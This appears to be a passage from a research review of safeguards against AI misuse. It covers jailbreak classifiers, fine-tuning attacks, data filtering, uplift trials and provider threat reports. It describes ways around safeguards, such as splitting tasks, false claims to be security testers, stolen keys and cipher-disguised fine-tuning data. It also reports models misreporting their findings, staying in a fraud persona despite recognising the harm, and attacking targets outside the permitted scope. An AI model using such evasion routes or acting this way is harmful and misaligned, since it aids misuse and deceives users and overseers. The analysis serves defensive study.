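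To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues screen all traffic with a lightweight check that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Because the first check doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In the final version, this check is a probe that uses calculations the main model has already made, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

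The table compares the versions. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Serious weaknesses per million test requests | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
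| Two stages with a probe | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The large reduction in compute matters because a provider is more likely to run a safeguard on all its traffic if it uses little compute. The refusal rate changed less than the 0.38% figure from 2025 suggests, because the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for this comparison.

The final system is probably more secure than the older design, but testers found too few weaknesses in it to show by how much. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the two systems were equally secure, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses in the final system on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The eight questions and the rewards also changed between some of the tests.

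No tester in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did find some for the version without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A reward programme in which testers find nothing therefore gives only a lower limit on what an attacker can do.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attack techniques on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one technique and to 32% with the other. An untrained person would have trouble spotting the extra mistakes. But the difference between the two techniques suggests that attackers could find others that lower the score less.

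The refusal rates in the table are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about dangerous chemistry or biology. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers. A chemist will therefore trigger the filter much more often than the average user. Trusted access programmes are meant for such people.

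### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests safeguards in cooperation with leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the effort required had grown. For two leading models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The expert could use a publicly known flaw to jailbreak the older model but needed a new attack for the newer one. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

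Seven hours of work is a serious obstacle for a casual misuser, but a determined group with the right expert could finish it in a day. In the earlier illustration, such safeguards would stop most of the 950 casual misusers but might only delay some of the 50 determined ones.

Protection also varies by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a UK AISI researcher, put the time needed to get past safeguards at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One reason is that some dangerous subjects have few harmless uses, so a provider can block them without inconveniencing many people. Cybersecurity is harder to block because defenders and attackers need much the same help.

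More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a company puts into them. Attack methods are also improving. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching for jailbreaks, the number of hours an expert needs to find one may become a poor measure of how strong a safeguard is.

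In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four hosted models under the same conditions and estimated what a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks would cost, as it reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak cost less than $300 for either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, and $24 in Grok's least protected subject. The US government had restricted Fable 5 in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic had to fix the flaw, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* (2026).

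Differences in safeguards between providers limit how much misuse any one provider can prevent. If Fable 5 refuses a harmful request, the user can spend $300 on a jailbreak for another provider's model. If that model is good enough for the task, Fable 5's stronger safeguards mainly affect which company's service the person uses.

### Fine-tuning services

The fine-tuning experiments Gomes cites, which used ten harmful examples and cost under $0.20, come from Qi, Zeng and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples and gave it prompts that OpenAI had published to demonstrate successful refusals. The altered model produced harmful answers, including biased content and disinformation. These results describe the models and the service as they were in 2023.

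Providers now commonly run a classifier over a customer's examples before fine-tuning and reject the dataset if it contains too much harmful material. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested what happens when a customer disguises that material. They used the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B as a stand-in for a hosted one and fine-tuned separate copies on harmless data and on seven kinds of disguised harmful data. OpenAI's moderation tool, a standard filter, caught at most 0.2% of the disguised material.

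Monitoring the fine-tuned model while people used it was more successful. A separate, stronger model caught nearly all the material in most disguises but only 46% in the worst case. Asking the fine-tuned model to check its own requests raised the worst case to 87%, but a provider can't trust this method because the customer's training data may have impaired the model's judgement. A probe worked best, catching at least 97% of the material in every disguise and over 99% in most, including one from a family that was left out of its training data. Its false alarm rate was low to moderate.

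Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against attackers who know about it and adapt, so these rates may be optimistic. Even so, the results suggest that a provider should keep monitoring a fine-tuned model after approving the fine-tuning data. Youstra and colleagues also cite Qi and colleagues, who found that ten harmless-looking examples were enough to make a model comply with 80.8% of harmful requests. Screening such a dataset for harmful content would flag little.

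### Leaving knowledge out

A developer cannot do this monitoring once a model's weights are public, but it can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some learned from ordinary text, and others from the same text without documents related to biological threats.

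The filter works in two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two matches, which is about 91% of them. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes any it labels dangerous, so advice to cover a cough can stay even if it mentions pathogens. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

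The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, but on general tests they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

Further tests measured how easily someone could teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, whereas earlier defences, added after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps. UK AISI, which took part in the work, describes filtering as more than ten times as effective against such retraining as those earlier defences. It notes that Anthropic has also found that filtering reduces harmful capabilities while keeping useful ones.

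O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 training steps many, since anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think finding good training material may be harder, because the test dataset and its questions cost more than $200,000 to produce and a truly dangerous collection might be even harder to assemble. But nobody knows how good such a collection would have to be.

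Filtered models could still use information in the request, and did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit-breaking, a further defence that disrupts the model's internal calculations when they touch on a forbidden subject, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the passage and retrained the model. This weakness is more serious for current models, which often have search tools, than for the small models in the experiment. A person without training may not know which documents to look for, but a model with a search tool could find some of them.

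O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data did not reliably stop models from producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, because few documents contain them, but fails for general tendencies, because a model can learn them from almost any part of the data. Their evidence is limited to small models and multiple-choice questions about biology.

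More recent results for protein models, which work with biological data instead of ordinary language, are less encouraging. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering in open-weight protein models removed the unwanted abilities and left others intact, but the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to retraining is the supply of data. If so, the effects of filtering should last longest in fields where the removed material is hard to collect again.

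### Weights that resist tampering

Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make its refusals permanent. The developer can simulate harmful fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights until the model still refuses harmful requests afterward. The developer can also adjust the weights so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general abilities enough to make it of little use to an attacker. Both methods aim to give open weights some of the protection that a hosted model has when its provider doesn't offer fine-tuning.

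Two leading fine-tuning defences for open-weight models are still weak. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised the share of successful attacks from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test.

Kuo and colleagues found that such defences can also make a model worse at following ordinary instructions. For the most dangerous subjects, leaving the knowledge out of a model looks more promising than adding safeguards around it.

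### Who attacks, and how often

The harm from misuse depends on how many people try to get past a safeguard, how likely each is to succeed and what they can do with the answers. These controlled tests all start with someone already trying, so they mostly measure the chance of success. If a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work, the harm depends heavily on whether 20 or 2,000 people with the necessary skill are looking for one. It depends just as much on whether the finder keeps the jailbreak private or posts it online, where others can use it in minutes, and on how quickly the provider notices.

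Paid testers also differ from real misusers. Anthropic selected its participants partly for ethical judgement and told them how the system worked and which answers had met the standard. A criminal would usually have less information. But the testers could earn their reward with answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks, while a group that wanted a weapon might keep trying for months.

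A successful jailbreak shows only that the model answered. UK AISI cautions that its measure doesn't establish whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it. The tests also don't measure how many would-be misusers an identity check turns away before they send a request, because the invited testers already had access. Estimating that would require data on who applies for an account, who gives up and who goes to another provider.

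## Trials of what people can do with and without a model

In the earlier example with 1,000 misusers, people denied access to the model were assumed to do no harm. But they still have search engines and textbooks, so the value of a restriction depends on how much more they could have done with the model.

Researchers call that addition "uplift", and they measure it by giving a model to some people and not to others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word can mislead because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

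### How an uplift trial works

The organisers recruit people who resemble the users they worry about, often novices, and assign them at random to two groups. One group gets a language model and the ordinary internet, while the control group gets the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone works on the same task, and judges score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't. The control group's results provide the baseline needed for the marginal-risk test.

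The result also depends on whether the organisers switch off the model's safeguards. If they do, the trial estimates what a person could get from the model without safeguards, which is what an access restriction would withhold if it were the only protection. If the safeguards stay on, the trial estimates what an ordinary customer could get, and a low result may be due to refusals rather than a weak model.

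### Attack plans in 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial at the research organisation RAND. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups and had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts rated every plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The final score was the geometric mean of the two ratings (the square root of their product), so a plan that was weak in either respect scored low.

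Plans written with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to work.

The control group had only four teams, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. An extra team of experienced jailbreakers got the highest score, 5.24, but mainly by reading published papers diligently, and only half the usual number of experts scored its plan. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating this trial and another early one as conclusive.

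### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), a research organisation that took part in the next trial, notes that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, with goals but no instructions. One group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The safety classifiers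 were off, though the models presumably still had their trained refusals. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

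Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant, and that row excludes people who dropped out, so its two groups are no longer strictly randomized. The models seemed to help people get started. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and its members succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

### From raw counts to an interval

Of the 77 people with models, 4 finished (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The main result is the ratio of these rates, 0.79. Taken literally, it means the models made people about a fifth less likely to finish. But if two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

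A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. A textbook approximation uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, here −0.236, and its standard error:

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.651

Moving 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −1.512 and 1.040, which convert from logarithms to ratios of 0.22 and 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method that works better with small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. The fractions 1/4 and 1/5 account for nearly all of the standard error, so the interval is wide because only nine of the 153 participants finished.

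The result is therefore consistent with models cutting novices' success to a quarter or multiplying it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the data, they added an analysis that pooled all five tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

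These ratios give a rough estimate of the share of successes that an access restriction prevents. If the same people would try with or without the model, denying all of them access prevents a share equal to 1 − 1/ratio. That is about 30% at a ratio of 1.42 and about 62% at 2.62. If the ratio is 1 or below, the restriction doesn't prevent any successes.

### Why written tasks show larger gains

Novices gain much more from models when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could use several models from the first half of 2025, again including o3 and Claude Opus 4, with safeguards on. With the models, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

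Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares the ratio of successes to failures between groups. Even the low end of the interval is a large effect, but the results on written questions come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models and were not randomly assigned.

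On a difficult virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Participants in a written test can hand in the model's answer as their own. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some participants would have done better to copy. In a laboratory, a person still has to do the work and notice when it is going wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a lack of skill, more than of knowledge, as often the main barrier for untrained people. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial found YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see how to do something.

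Missing skill explains only part of the gap, however. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from that trial. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made bench skills look like the obstacle. But many had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56. (The 29 may also have been the more careful participants, so the others might not have done as well at the bench even with the right pieces.)

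The models had often given wrong advice at this step, and novices could not easily tell. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The 2025 trial therefore probably understates how much current models can help a novice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which makes inexperience a weak safeguard.

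### From advice to agents in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity trials have gone out of date even faster. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran a randomised trial for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, and half of them could use AI, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

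Safeguards were on in this trial too. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants needed at least three further requests to get round the refusals. This slowed them down, which has some value, but came nowhere near stopping them.

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a second test of the same challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave them to Claude Code, a program that lets a Claude model work on a computer by itself. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using the publicly available models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The person running it supplied no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge and occasionally dealt with a stuck process. Participants in the original trial had struggled for up to eight hours with models less than a year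 older.

When a model only gives advice, uplift depends on how well the user understands and applies that advice. An agent does the work itself, so the user may need little more than the ability to install a program. Restricting access to an agent therefore withholds labour as well as knowledge, though in this case the capable models were already public.

People still add something on less predictable tasks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied penetration testing, in which security workers, with the owner's permission, attack a system to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They chose that model partly because it rarely refused such work. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same kind of simulated network.

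Participants with the model made more valid findings, covered more machines and got into the internal part of the network more often. But a participant without it got the highest individual score, and the same AI system working alone failed to get into any internal machine. The RAND test used a different model and a more structured task, so the two results don't conflict. Participants with the model also attacked targets outside the permitted area much more often, which suggests that putting a person in charge of an agent is not enough to keep it within bounds.

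### Who would miss the model most

In cybersecurity, restricting access to a model probably matters most for people who want to do harm but lack the skill. On RAND's easiest attack, unskilled users gained more from a model than technical users did, although the evidence for that difference is weak. Agents can also now do whole tasks for people without the skill. Skilled attackers can do more on their own, but a restriction may still reduce their speed and reach. Because one skilled attacker can do far more damage than a beginner, even a small gain from a model could be important.

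Keeping complete novices away from the models of mid-2025 would probably have prevented little successful laboratory work in biology. Judging by how the novices failed, people with some laboratory training may be the greater concern, because they can recognise bad advice and carry out good advice. However, none of these trials compared trained biologists with and without a model in a laboratory.

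The control groups are also poorly suited to decisions about restricting a single model, because people denied access to it can use other models instead of plain web search. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which reports a study with 527 teams of non-experts, aims to compare a new model with existing public tools but defines those tools as internet access. To measure the effect of restricting one model, researchers would have to give the control group the best model that anyone can get. A strong model might show a large uplift over web search but hardly any over its nearest competitor.

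### Harmless tasks and real attacks

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) argues that researchers should interpret safety evaluations as carefully as any other experiment and ask which claims the measurements support. Hong and colleagues, for example, tested participants on separate laboratory tasks. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and a real attacker could fail at any of these. RAND's simulated targets had no defenders who might notice an intrusion and respond.

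Other differences make the trials' results look too reassuring. Hong and colleagues' participants could work on the tasks only during the sessions, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work to the model. A determined group could practise for a year, learn to use the models well and recruit someone who already has the missing skill. Nobody knows whether these advantages would outweigh the extra obstacles. Like the tests of safeguards, the trials do not measure how many people would try.

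## Misuse that providers have found on their own services

Providers' threat reports describe people who misused a model for their own reasons, rather than at researchers' request as in jailbreak tests and uplift trials. They also describe how these people got access and what they did with it. A particularly detailed report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance, weapons software and biological research.

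This is observational evidence. Anthropic didn't choose who would use Claude and had no similar group working without it to compare them with, so its estimates of how much Claude helped are its investigators' judgements. It also selected the cases because they were notable or new, and doesn't consider them typical, so they are better evidence of how misuse happens than of how often it happens.

### How barred users get in

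Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, yet many of the people it caught misusing the model were working from those countries. Some used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, some opened accounts under false identities, and others used stolen API keys. An API key works like a password for programs, so anyone who has it can send requests in the owner's name and at the owner's expense. Customers sometimes leave keys exposed in published software, and stolen keys are bought and sold.

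Proxy resellers, which pass on access to people the provider does not admit, use all of these sources. Some also cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" but supplied a different model, then stole the customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

An identity check when an account is opened would help against some of these routes more than others.

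| Route | Whom the provider sees | Would an identity check at sign-up help? |
|---|---|---|
| VPN | Someone in a permitted country | Yes, if it establishes where the person lives |
| False account | Someone who doesn't exist | Yes, unless the user has forged or stolen papers |
| Stolen key | A genuine customer | No, because the customer has already passed |
| Proxy reseller | One account holder | Only against the reseller, not the people it serves |

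Anthropic can demand identification later if it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. But criminals also attack identity checks. One Russian-speaking group tricked people into completing genuine checks for other online services and then took over their sessions.

The same group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released and that only staff could use. It tried more than a dozen methods, and all of them failed, but it did steal working customer keys for released models from one company.

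### From one espionage campaign to common practice

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier case. In September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

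The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. As in the hospital engineer's case, the model had only their word for who they were. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity through its monitoring, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. Claude had hindered the attackers somewhat by exaggerating its findings and reporting passwords that didn't work.

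By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers of every class it investigated, from state spies to lone individuals, directing teams of AI agents. Free software now provides much of what this requires, so attackers no longer have to build it themselves.

Splitting harmful work into smaller tasks also remains an effective way around safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller tasks in later sessions. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted this weakness in 2023.

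### Three weeks on a victim's key

The clearest case of a stolen key involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. During their break-ins, they also took the victims' AI keys. One attacker then used a stolen key for about three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain, probing an identity service and continuing an attack on a non-profit organisation. The attacker also used it to work on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

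Anthropic points out that criminals can sell a stolen key, use it to get computing power that someone else pays for, and conceal who they are, because the provider sees the activity under the victim's name. The criminals had taken all the keys from Anthropic's customers, not from its own systems.

Three weeks is a long time at the speed these attackers worked. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took the data of roughly 200 organisations, all customers of one software company, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

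Vetting would not have prevented this, since the key's owner was a legitimate customer. A stricter login wouldn't necessarily help either, because it protects a person signing in, not a key stored inside a program. The provider can still notice when an account suddenly starts doing something new. That is harder if the thief mixes the stolen use with the owner's normal traffic, as a French-speaking hacktivist did in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist worked alone for a month, using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly linked to European politics.

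Anthropic says campaigns of this size would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible and fits RAND's finding that an agent could complete simulated attacks for a user without cybersecurity knowledge. However, the attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive emails rather than any fundamentally new kind of attack, so Claude mainly saved them labour. Blocking their access to Claude would have removed that saving only if they couldn't get similar help from another model.

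### Biologists behind a reseller

Anthropic's five biology cases concern working scientists, and the company doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It withholds their names and countries. In one case, a reseller that looked like a single customer was serving more than a dozen unrelated people, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application for a state-associated laboratory, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan, in about an hour. The application proposed to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, evade the immune system, and to weaken one by removing a gene. Similar knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen another virus's ability to evade the immune system. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

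The harm here is hard to estimate. The application described access to high-containment facilities, so the applicants may well have been able to write it themselves, only more slowly. But the laboratory trials didn't cover trained biologists like them.

The classifiers did better on requests closer to their purpose. In May 2026, they blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The platform's developer responded to the refusals by sending sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. This is direct evidence that people who meet a restriction may go elsewhere, which Gomes could support only indirectly.

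Another researcher, who was planning experiments on bird flu in mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on its stronger models, and judges that the help was mainly clerical.

In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. The classifiers hardly interfered, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not to assess new research by experts.

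Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. A country ban therefore mostly affected harmless work, even among users the company had specific reason to worry about.

Anthropic concludes that in highly technical dual-use fields, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because it can't reliably identify the user's intent. The company wants classifiers to guard the most dangerous content, and trusted access programmes to open the rest to users whose identity and institution it has checked. It also wants to keep enough data to notice misuse later. The chikungunya platform shows the need for this, because it had used a service that kept no record of its requests.

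The cases support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. They are real examples of the argument about intent that Wybitul made in 2025. But these scientists did work at real institutions, and an identity check would have confirmed it. A trusted access programme would have kept them out only by refusing their institutions or countries, which is a political judgement about whom to trust. Such a programme also needs other providers to do something similar. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, emphasises that no law required Anthropic to block the five cases.

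### Dating apps with few real people

A company in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The personas produced about 2.36 million messages. Users paid to keep chatting, and the apps claimed that everyone on them was human.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the company paid to make video calls and do other things Claude couldn't. A second provider's model suggested replies for these workers to use, and a third provider's model made pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) had already noted in February that malicious users may rely on different models at different stages of their work.

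Claude's trained refusals did almost nothing to stop this fraud. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed that the user had been deceived into paying. The whole fraud was visible only across accounts. In a few exchanges, including some where the user had mentioned serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

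The company got its access through Chinese proxy resellers, so better enforcement against resellers would have raised its costs. Limiting access to the strongest models would probably have made little difference, because many models, including some that anyone can download, can easily hold a flirtatious conversation.

### Influence campaigns on ChatGPT

OpenAI has also found people getting around its country restrictions. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign. Both groups connected through VPNs, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The pro-Russian users whose accounts OpenAI had banned in August also connected through VPNs, according to *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

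The Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the group used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to its superiors, and less often to make fake documents. In one operation, the group said it had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly to news of one event. OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has found, although it relied mainly on impersonation.

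The Iranian group benefited more from the model. It invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and their pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years ago. The group also used ChatGPT to write social media comments, which attracted little attention.

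Anthropic's report also describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Hardly anyone seems to have read them. The Iranians reached a larger audience with about a hundredth as many articles because they placed them with existing outlets. If influence depends mainly on distribution, capping how much text an account can produce won't reduce it very much. A country ban wouldn't have stopped the agency either, because it worked from a country where Claude is available. Audience figures don't measure persuasion, and DiResta (2026) cautions in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it remains unclear whether such campaigns change public opinion.

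OpenAI judged that both operations resembled operations from before AI but "used AI to make some of the workflows easier". Using a hosted model also made them easier to catch. OpenAI learned what the Russians were doing from their reports to their superiors, or at least what they claimed to be doing, since they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. Had they written the reports with an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider would have seen them. Providers therefore lose information when they drive such users off hosted services, and the loss is most serious when those users can do the same work with an open model.

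### What remains after a ban

A ban disrupts an operation most when the operation needs the model every day. The dating personas would stop working, at least until the company found new accounts or another model. A ban has much less effect on someone who has already built what they wanted. A consultant in Mali used a single Claude subscription to design a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, intended to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban stopped Claude's work on the design, but the system kept operating because it runs on local models. Before Anthropic banned them, weapons developers in Yemen had likewise built simulation software that worked without Claude.

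Bans can also be short-lived. The operator behind the chikungunya platform regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. Work on the virus also continued, and Claude helped edit papers that now described the changes as a loss of function. A provider that bans one account at a time may only force such an operator to spend a little more on accounts. Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and ban those accounts together.

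### What the reports leave uncounted

A count of detected cases doesn't measure how much misuse there is. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If the company caught half of all such accounts, there were about 1,660, and if it caught one in twenty, there were more than 16,000. A rise in bans from one year to the next could mean more misuse or better detection. Without the total number of users or requests, nobody can turn the count into a rate and compare it between models or providers.

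The missing cases also distort the comparison between types of control. People who give up when they meet a country ban or an identity check never appear in a threat report, but people who get past one may, so the reports make access restrictions look weaker than they are. The reports presumably also miss the most careful misusers and everyone who uses an open-weight model from the start, which makes the overall problem look smaller than it is. Providers also see little beyond their own services. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could observe only the attackers' use of Claude.

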